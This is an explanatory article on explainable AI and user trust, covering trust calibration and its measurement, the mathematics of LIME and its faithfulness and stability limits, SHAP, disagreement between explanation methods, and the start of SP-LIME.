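# Explainable AI and user trust: LIME, Weitz's virtual-agent studies and intelligible models in medicine

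## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and what could an explanation add?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand why a system produced a particular output. Its supporters want explanations for several reasons, including finding faults and checking for discrimination. Another very common reason is trust, because they expect people to be more willing to trust and use an AI system if its outputs come with reasons. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a large XAI programme from 2017 to 2021. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reports that the programme aimed to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important because an explanation does not help people if it leads them to trust a faulty system.

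### Black boxes and two remedies

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to a category, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a photograph of skin, or "flu" or "no flu" for a patient's record. Developers gather examples whose correct categories they already know, and a training procedure adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs match those categories well, so nobody has to write out the rules. The developers then test the classifier on examples they held back from training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. A large classifier can contain millions of these adjusted numbers, and someone could read all of them and still not know why it labelled a particular patient "flu". Researchers call such a model a black box because a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

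One remedy is to replace the black box with an intelligible model, whose structure people can read, such as a short tree of yes-or-no questions or a sum of a few weighted terms. The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which produces post-hoc explanations by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input. In the paper's opening example, the explanation of a flu prediction lists symptoms from the patient's record with a weight for each. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Such a list, with a number for each part of the input, is called a feature attribution.

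Intelligible models and post-hoc explanations each have a weakness. A model stays intelligible only if it is fairly small. Ferrario and Loi (2022) remark in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no more interpretable than other models. A post-hoc explanation can be used with any model, but it is separate from the model and may not match what the model does. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded at the outset that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, which would defeat the purpose of explaining it.

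Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a prediction that a particular patient has flu, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. The two can differ, as when age matters a lot in a risk model overall but hardly at all for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues required LIME's explanations to be faithful only near the input being explained. The problem does not arise in the same way with an intelligible model, because the rules or curves that describe the whole model also produce each prediction.

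### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers long before XAI. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the machine or its advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may not have time to switch on a system they trust, or may have to use one they distrust because there is no alternative.

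In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy with respect to a stated "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, if it is capable of keeping that contract. People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look polished, that trust is unwarranted even if the program is good, because the user would still trust it if the model got worse. They propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If the ratings don't change, they depend on something other than the model's quality.

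Trust exists only where there is risk, so many easy experiments cannot measure it. A participant who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing when the AI is wrong, does not depend on it, so asking that person "Do you trust this model?" reveals very little.

It also matters whether a person is trusting a prediction or a model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the first as trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and the second as expecting the model to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor has to decide whether to trust a prediction, while a hospital considering buying the system has to decide whether to trust the model. Accuracy on held-back examples can mislead the hospital. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and test data. A model could score well there by using the ID number, which carries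 no information about new patients. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, but a feature attribution would list the ID number among the features the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose a local explanation for the doctor and a well-chosen set of explained predictions for the hospital.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis pooled, 60 used surveys or questionnaires. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues set out in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published as a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include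 "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Researchers reverse the ratings for the five distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12.

To develop the scale, Jian and colleagues had 120 people rate how closely 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Words rated high for trust tended to be rated low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95, so the researchers treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension. Thirty more people rated the similarity of 30 of the words, pair by pair, and the clusters of similar words became the scale's 12 statements. The team said the proposed scale still needed validation, ideally by checking that ratings and actual use of a system fall together as it deteriorates.

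Researchers adopted the scale widely anyway. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's entry on it, *Trust in Automation* (2025), it is unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements as opposed to the words. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original form skews answers towards the positive end. The scale did better in a later study, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), which gave 270 people short stories in which a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app performed well or badly. Scores were clearly higher after good performance, and they predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice.

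People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only partly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's advice. But following wrong advice raises agreement as much as following right advice does. A more informative measure is how often people reject the AI's advice when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate;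 13 reported overreliance and eight underreliance.

Even when people follow correct advice, they might have reached the same answer alone. So in 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided first, then saw the advice, and then could revise their decision. Researchers can compare the two decisions to count how often people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice.

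### Raising trust or calibrating it

These measures serve two rival aims, raising trust and calibrating it. An explanation meant to raise trust succeeds when questionnaire scores or agreement go up. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, so an explanation meant to produce it should sometimes lower trust. Lee and See gave examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

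XAI researchers have often blurred two aims: helping people judge when to trust a system, and getting them to trust it. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses the "explainability-trust hypothesis", the assumption that explainability promotes trust. It objects that this hypothesis covers only how explanations help people recognise correct predictions, when they might equally help people recognise wrong ones. The survey also finds the two aims blurred in Ribeiro and colleagues, who wanted explanations to show when *not* to trust a prediction but also wrote of "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively".

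Jacovi and colleagues use an extreme case to show how calibrating trust could help users. Imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, no better than a coin toss, but is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others. If an explanation reveals that pattern, a loan officer can tell which scores deserve attention and anticipate the model's errors, even though the model is no more accurate than before. To do this, the officer must understand how the model really works and know enough about lending to judge whether its method is sensible. However clear the explanation, it gives no such grounds for trust to a layperson who has no expectations about the task.

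An invented example shows how much the two aims can differ. An AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80. A user makes the final decision, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI (of 100) | 68 | 92 |
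| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 80 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one. Correct decisions are therefore the right answers followed plus the wrong answers rejected, which gives 60 + 12 = 72 without explanations and 76 + 4 = 80 with them. Explanations also increased reliance, as the user agreed with the system in 24 more cases. But the user became worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, the user followed 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. With explanations, the user followed 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of 15 points.

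The improvement comes entirely from deferring more, and a user who always defers can only be as accurate as the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people's accuracy approaches the AI's as they follow it more often. The user here now gets 80 cases right, the same number the AI would get with nobody checking it. The agreement rate alone could not have revealed this, because a user who agrees in 92 cases may make anywhere from 72 to 88 correct decisions, depending on which eight answers the user rejects.

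With explanations, the user rejects 16 fewer right answers but accepts 8 more wrong ones. This makes things worse if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, as it easily might in medicine. These numbers are invented, but real experiments raise a milder form of the same concern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

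### Trust as less monitoring

People also agree with an AI more when they check its outputs less. Ferrario and Loi adopt the view that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. On this view, a doctor who reviews every output with colleagues may be using the AI but does not trust it very much. "Explainability fosters trust" should then mean that explanations justify believing that the AI is trustworthy, and that this belief leads the doctor to monitor it less.

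Ferrario and Loi argue that this claim is implausible for the AI's own user. A record of testing on many cases shows that an AI is reliable, and the reasons for a single output cannot replace that record. Studying those reasons is also a form of monitoring. Some doctors may well relax because an explanation is on the screen, but the explanation does not justify their relaxing. Ferrario and Loi accept that developers can use explanations to find and fix faults, but argue that the improved model's test results are what justify trusting it.

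They think the claim is more plausible if it is about the public's trust in the doctor and the AI together. Their example is a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a photograph of a skin lesion. The AI is on average more accurate than doctors of similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the pixels that contributed most to the AI's output lie well away from the lesion, and the dermatologist overrules the AI. The explanation makes the pair more reliable without changing the AI's own reliability, and patients have better reason to trust the pair because the doctor does not fully trust the AI.

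A critic could reject this definition. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, a doctor can trust a system and still check it, just as pilots check instruments they think well of. The practical point holds under either definition. In the invented example, the pair also became more reliable, going from 72 correct decisions to 80, but it did so through less checking, and a hospital could have had the same 80 by removing the user. The dermatologist, by contrast, catches an error that the AI alone would not. That depends on the highlighted pixels being the ones that drove the output. If the explanation is unfaithful, the dermatologist may overrule a correct diagnosis because of a picture that has little to do with how the model reached it.

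## How does LIME explain a prediction, and when does it misdescribe the model?

LIME removes parts of one input at random, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple formula, called the surrogate, to the results. The numbers in the surrogate are the explanation, and they describe the black box only as far as the surrogate behaves like it.

### From an input to a list of weights

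Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that sorted posts from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Someone might want to know why the classifier put a particular post under "Atheism".

LIME first needs a description of the post that a person can read, since the classifier may work with long lists of numbers. It lists the distinct words in the post and marks each one 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original post is all ones. Ribeiro and colleagues call this list the interpretable representation. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels, and a 0 means that LIME has greyed the patch out. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the extra step needed for tables of measurements. The software divides the range of each column into boxes, four by default, that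 hold equal shares of the training data. A 1 then means that a value falls in the same box as the value in the record being explained.

Next, LIME makes altered copies of the post. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 copies by default, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020). LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability it gives to "Atheism". These runs take most of the time. In 2016, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain one prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

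LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, because a copy missing two of the post's fifty words is better evidence of how the classifier treats the post than a copy missing forty.

A post can contain hundreds of words, and a coefficient for each would be too many for a user to read easily, so the user sets a maximum number of words, K. LIME chooses the words with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients. It starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every coefficient zero, then reduces it until K words have nonzero coefficients. Because the penalty also shrinks those coefficients, LIME then drops it and fits a weighted linear model to the K words alone.

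For one post, LIME's explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the collection, and its 94% accuracy on held-back posts did not reveal the problem because those posts shared the pattern. LIME can also help explain an image classifier's errors. When Inception labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, the image patches that counted most towards "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which both instruments have.

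### The formulas

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input *x* as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here *f* is the black box, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question. *G* is the family of simple models that may serve as explanations, *g* is one member, and "argmin" means the *g* that minimizes the bracketed expression. *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* near *x*, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations it is zero if *g* uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too much computation, so LIME approximates them with the Lasso step.

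The mismatch *L* is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

Each copy has two forms. The list of ones and zeros is z′, which goes into the surrogate, and *z* is the actual text or picture, which goes into the black box. The difference between the two outputs is the surrogate's error on that copy. LIME squares it, so that large errors count for much more than small ones, and multiplies it by the copy's weight. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

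πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and for images it uses the straight-line distance. The width σ, or bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy has weight 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at twice that distance. If σ is small, only near-identical copies matter, while a very large σ makes all copies count almost equally. The formulas don't determine the value of σ.

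The surrogate itself is a weighted sum:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_K z′_K

The coefficient w₁ is the amount the first word adds to the surrogate's output when it is present, and LIME shows the user the word coefficients as the explanation. The intercept w₀ is the surrogate's output when none of the K words is present. Ribeiro and colleagues leave it out of their formula, but Mardaoui and Garreau include it in their account of the software, and it matters, as a small example shows.

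### Two words, two models

In this example with invented outputs, two different classifiers both give a 0.90 probability of "Atheism" to a post containing only the words "Posting" and "God". Each word can be kept or removed, so only four versions of the post are possible.

| Words present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "God" only | 0.30 | 0.10 |
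| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the first model, "Posting" adds 0.60 whether or not "God" is there (from 0.25 to 0.85, or from 0.30 to 0.90), and "God" always adds 0.05. LIME returns exactly these coefficients, 0.60 and 0.05, with an intercept of 0.25. Since the surrogate matches all four outputs, the weights on the versions don't affect the coefficients. But without an intercept, and with the four versions weighted equally, LIME would spread the 0.25 over the two words and return about 0.77 and 0.22, which makes "God" look more than four times as influential as it is.

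The second model gives a high output only when both words are present. No weighted sum can match that exactly, so LIME's fit is an approximation that depends on how much each version of the post counts. If all four versions count equally, the best fit has an intercept of −0.10 and a coefficient of 0.40 for each word. It gives 0.70 for the full post, where the model gives 0.90, and 0.30 for each version with a single word, where the model gives 0.10.

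Now suppose the kernel gives weight 1 to the full post, 0.5 to each version with only one of the two words, and 0.1 to the version with neither. Each coefficient rises to about 0.64, and the intercept falls to −0.43. If the version with neither word gets no weight, each coefficient becomes 0.80.

So LIME can return 0.40, 0.64 or 0.80 for the same word, post and model, and all three are calculated correctly. Deleting one word from the actual post lowers the output by 0.80. The figure of 0.40 is the average of that drop and the drop of zero that occurs when the other word is already missing. But all three explanations omit the main fact about this model, which is that each word has no effect without the other. A reader who sees two equal positive coefficients would expect a post containing only "God" to score somewhere in the middle, but it scores as low as an empty post.

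The effect also occurs outside toy models. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's usual exponential kernel with another one significantly changed how much of a non-linear effect LIME attributed to each feature.

### The original test of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful by applying it to models that people can read, because with a black box they could not have checked which words the model used. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME then produced a ten-word explanation for each of 400 test reviews per dataset, using 15,000 altered copies of each review. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words that the models had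 used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features. It is weaker evidence that the coefficients are right, since the score depends only on whether a word appears in the explanation. In the two-word example, LIME would score 100% whether it returned 0.40, 0.64 or 0.80. The models were also much simpler than the ones people most want explained, which is hard to avoid in a test that requires the correct answers to be known.

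Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of parts that are present or absent. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the tone covers the whole picture. Second, a model may be so far from linear, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful. LIME can measure how well its surrogate fits the altered copies, and they suggested showing this to the user. They left open how many copies LIME needs, but described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise".

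### Different runs, different explanations

LIME chooses its copies at random, so a second run on the same input uses different copies and can select different features. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how often this happens. They generated artificial data with eight features and used a small decision tree to sort the examples into six groups by the first three features. Each group had its own rule for setting the label, which used only three of the eight features. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on these data. They then ran LIME 100 times on one example from each group and recorded the top three features each time.

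The selected features varied between runs. More seriously, LIME mostly picked the three features that sorted examples into groups, and in several groups it missed the features that mattered locally, which are the ones it is meant to find. When Zhang and colleagues drew the copies for an example in one of these groups from a region a tenth as wide, LIME clearly identified the three locally important features.

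This test checked LIME's explanations against the rule that generated the data, but LIME was explaining a forest trained on that data. The forest may have relied too heavily on the sorting features, in which case LIME was partly right about it. But that would not easily explain why the result changed with a narrower region, because the forest was the same both times.

LIME's explanations were stable in some tests. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME kept selecting the same five features: juvenile felony count, number of prior offences, days in jail, race and age. For a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, the top words for one post were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in run after run, while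 the words for another post were mostly uninformative. Those uninformative words may well come from a flaw in the classifier, since a faithful explanation of a bad model can include bad reasons.

More copies reduce the variation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients for text settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee is weak for long documents because its worst-case bound on the number of copies needed grows with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words. In their experiments on reviews of about 30 distinct words, however, the default 5,000 copies gave results close to the predicted values.

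### How wide is "local"?

Even with unlimited copies, the explanation depends on the width of the kernel. Garreau and von Luxburg derived what LIME returns for tabular data when the black box is linear, the easiest case. Much of the result is reassuring, since the coefficients are proportional to the true effects of the features, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

However, the factor of proportionality differs between features and changes with the width. Garreau and von Luxburg took a model with ten features, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, that used only the first two, with equal strength and in opposite directions. With a width of 1, LIME's coefficients for these features were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, so the explanation omitted one of the two features the model used.

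This happens because LIME reduces each measurement to whether it falls in the same box as the original value. If the original value lies in a middle box, some copies have higher values and others lower ones. At one particular width these balance, so the weighted average outside the box equals the average inside it. LIME then finds no difference between values inside and outside the box, and the feature disappears from the explanation. Repeating the run would not reveal the problem, because the coefficient would be close to zero every time.

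Garreau and von Luxburg simplified LIME slightly. For example, they measured distance between the actual values, while the software measures it between the ones and zeros. They analysed the default version in a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). They found that it also gives coefficients proportional to the true ones for linear models, but that it produces artefacts that can mislead for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

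LIME has the same difficulty with text. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a small width and in favour of it at a larger one. Users shown these two explanations would disagree about the direction of the word's influence. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

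Their other results are more favourable. They built a model that returned 1 if a review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large coefficients to these three words and coefficients near zero to the rest. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) similarly found that LIME's explanations for images make sense for linear models and simple shape detectors. The theory therefore supports LIME for simple models, but it explains much less about how LIME behaves on large neural networks.

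### Copies that nobody would write

LIME analyzes a model by altering copies of an input and recording the model's outputs. In the text version, every number of deletions from one word to all of them is equally likely, so an average copy has lost about half its distinct words. If a classifier was trained on whole posts, its training data contained few such fragments, and its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary posts. The same concern applies to photographs with half their patches greyed out. In tabular data, LIME samples each column separately, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old patient who has smoked for thirty years. The kernel gives less weight to copies that are further from the original, but even a close copy can be impossible.

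Removing one word can also change how the model represents the others. Many text classifiers score each word by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere, then rescale the scores so that the vector they form has a fixed length. When LIME deletes half the words, the scores of the remaining ones rise. Mardaoui and Garreau calculated that, for a linear model and with a wide kernel in LIME, the explanation overstates every word's contribution by a factor of about 1.36. Because the factor is roughly the same for all words, their ranking stays the same, but this is not guaranteed for a non-linear model.

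### Repairs

Researchers have proposed so many improved versions of LIME that Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) wrote a survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, to help people choose between them. They also keep an up-to-date website to accompany it. The survey groups LIME's problems under faithfulness, stability and fit to particular kinds of data.

Some repairs change how LIME makes its copies. *ABLE* (2025) lists several, including *GLIME* (2023), CALIME and USLIME, on the grounds that a surrogate's quality depends heavily on the points used to fit it. ABLE itself builds the local model from adversarial pairs, which use inputs altered slightly to change the original model's answer. These points show where a decision flips, which random deletions may miss.

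Other researchers use nonlinear surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduced HF-LIME and compared it with LIME and another variant, LEMON, on several datasets and three kinds of classifier. HF-LIME's outputs were closer to the black box's on every dataset and with every classifier, and the differences were statistically significant. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-based surrogate. Such surrogates could in principle represent the model that needs both words, which a linear one cannot. However, they are harder to read than a list of words with numbers, which is a drawback because LIME is meant to explain models that are themselves hard to read.

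A third response is to leave LIME unchanged and report how well it worked, as *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) did for models used in energy systems. For each case, the project calculated R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and ran LIME ten times to measure how much the coefficients varied around their average. On a fault-detection task, the explanations were very consistent across the runs.

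Both checks are useful, and a user who sees a low score should ignore the explanation. A high score is less informative, because coefficients can be consistent and still wrong, like the zero in Garreau and von Luxburg's example. R² measures the fit only on the copies that LIME made, weighted as LIME weighted them. In the two-word example, R² is about 0.67 when all four versions count equally and 0.87 with the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the version with neither word gets no weight, R² is 1, but the explanation still doesn't show that the words work only together.

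### SHAP and the disagreement between methods

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which is the best-known alternative to LIME. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. In the model that needs both words, the first word to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 0.80, so each gets an average of 0.40. Added to the 0.10 for the empty post, these shares give the whole prediction of 0.90. LIME with equal weights also gave 0.40 each, but its intercept of −0.10 brought the total to only 0.70. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's values are the only ones that always add up in this way, give nothing to absent features, and never fall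 when a model changes so that a feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression produces these values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses a different kernel, which gives a copy with *s* of *M* features present a weight of (M − 1) / [C · s · (M − s)], where C is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *M*. The weight is infinite when all the features or none of them are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points. SHAP usually has to estimate its values from samples, and in practice it often treats features as independent, so it can test the model on the same impossible patients as LIME.

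Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often met disagreements. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

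Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on the same predictions: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. On a neural network that classified news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed less on tables with few features. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches, while some gradient methods, which score single pixels, had almost no correlation with each other. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, so these differences don't come from too few samples.

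Explanation methods can disagree and all be correct. If one method reports the effect of deleting a word from the actual post and another reports an average over many versions of the post, they will give 0.80 and 0.40 for the same word. But a user rarely knows which quantity a method reports. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, most of whom had used such methods, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

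Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is a poor way to calibrate trust. An explanation is most useful when it reveals that a model relies on something odd, such as the word "Posting", but a user who prefers the more sensible-looking explanation will tend to reject that one. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can make explanations hide what a model uses, so an innocent-looking explanation does not show that a model is unbiased.

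*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that different explanation methods give more similar results, with the developer setting how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What an attribution cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether feature attribution can answer the questions people use it to answer. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark on the film.

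Their theorem covers attributions that are both *complete* and *linear*. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' comparison. Ordinary LIME is not complete. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a regression like LIME's guarantees the right total only if it puts infinite weight on the full and empty inputs, as SHAP does.

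Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can use a complete and linear attribution to tell reliably how the output responds to a feature near the input. In the worst case, the user does no better than guessing. Their proof is by construction. Suppose one model's output rises with the credit score near this applicant's score, and another model's output falls. The attribution also depends on the comparison cases, which lie further away. Each model can be altered there until the attribution gives the credit score exactly the same number in both, so someone who sees only that number cannot tell which model they have.

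Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case can be rare. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against direct tests of how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. On tabular data, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were local and these methods look only at the area around the input. At other times they did no better than guessing, and nothing showed in advance which would happen. All the methods failed on images, but LIME's result there needs some caution because the experiments treated single pixels as features and used only 100 samples, whereas LIME normally uses whole patches and many more samples.

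They recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark, a user can change the watermark many times, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. They calculated that for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. That is only four times the number of copies that LIME makes by default for a single text. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the user has to suspect the watermark already. LIME can help users find features to test. Nobody who built the newsgroup classifier would have thought to test the word "Posting", but once it appears at the top of an explanation, anyone can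 delete it from a few hundred posts and count how many of the labels change.

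## What did the first LIME experiments show about trust?

A LIME explanation covers one prediction, but someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier has to judge the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, a procedure that chooses a few explanations for a person to read. They tested it with simulated users and then with people.

### Choosing which explanations to show

SP-LIME takes a budget, B, which is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Predictions picked at random could have nearly identical explanations, so SP-LIME looks for a set of up to B explanations that together cover as many of the important features as possible.

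It first runs LIME on every input in a collection and puts the results in a table, W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. It is zero if the explanation leaves that feature out. For text, each word then gets an importance score:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

A word that figures in many explanations scores higher than one that figures in few. The coverage of a set V of chosen inputs is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

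c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · 1[ Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so showing the same word twice adds nothing to coverage. The aim is to find the set of at most B inputs with the greatest coverage. Finding the best set can take far too long for a large collection, so SP-LIME chooses greedily. It starts with the input whose explanation covers the most, then keeps adding the input that increases coverage the most until it has B. Coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity (SP stands for "submodular pick"), so the greedy choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

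Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a toy table of five documents and five words, from which SP-LIME picks the second and fifth documents. The arrangement below gives the same result, where a 1 means that the word appears in the document's explanation.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
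| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

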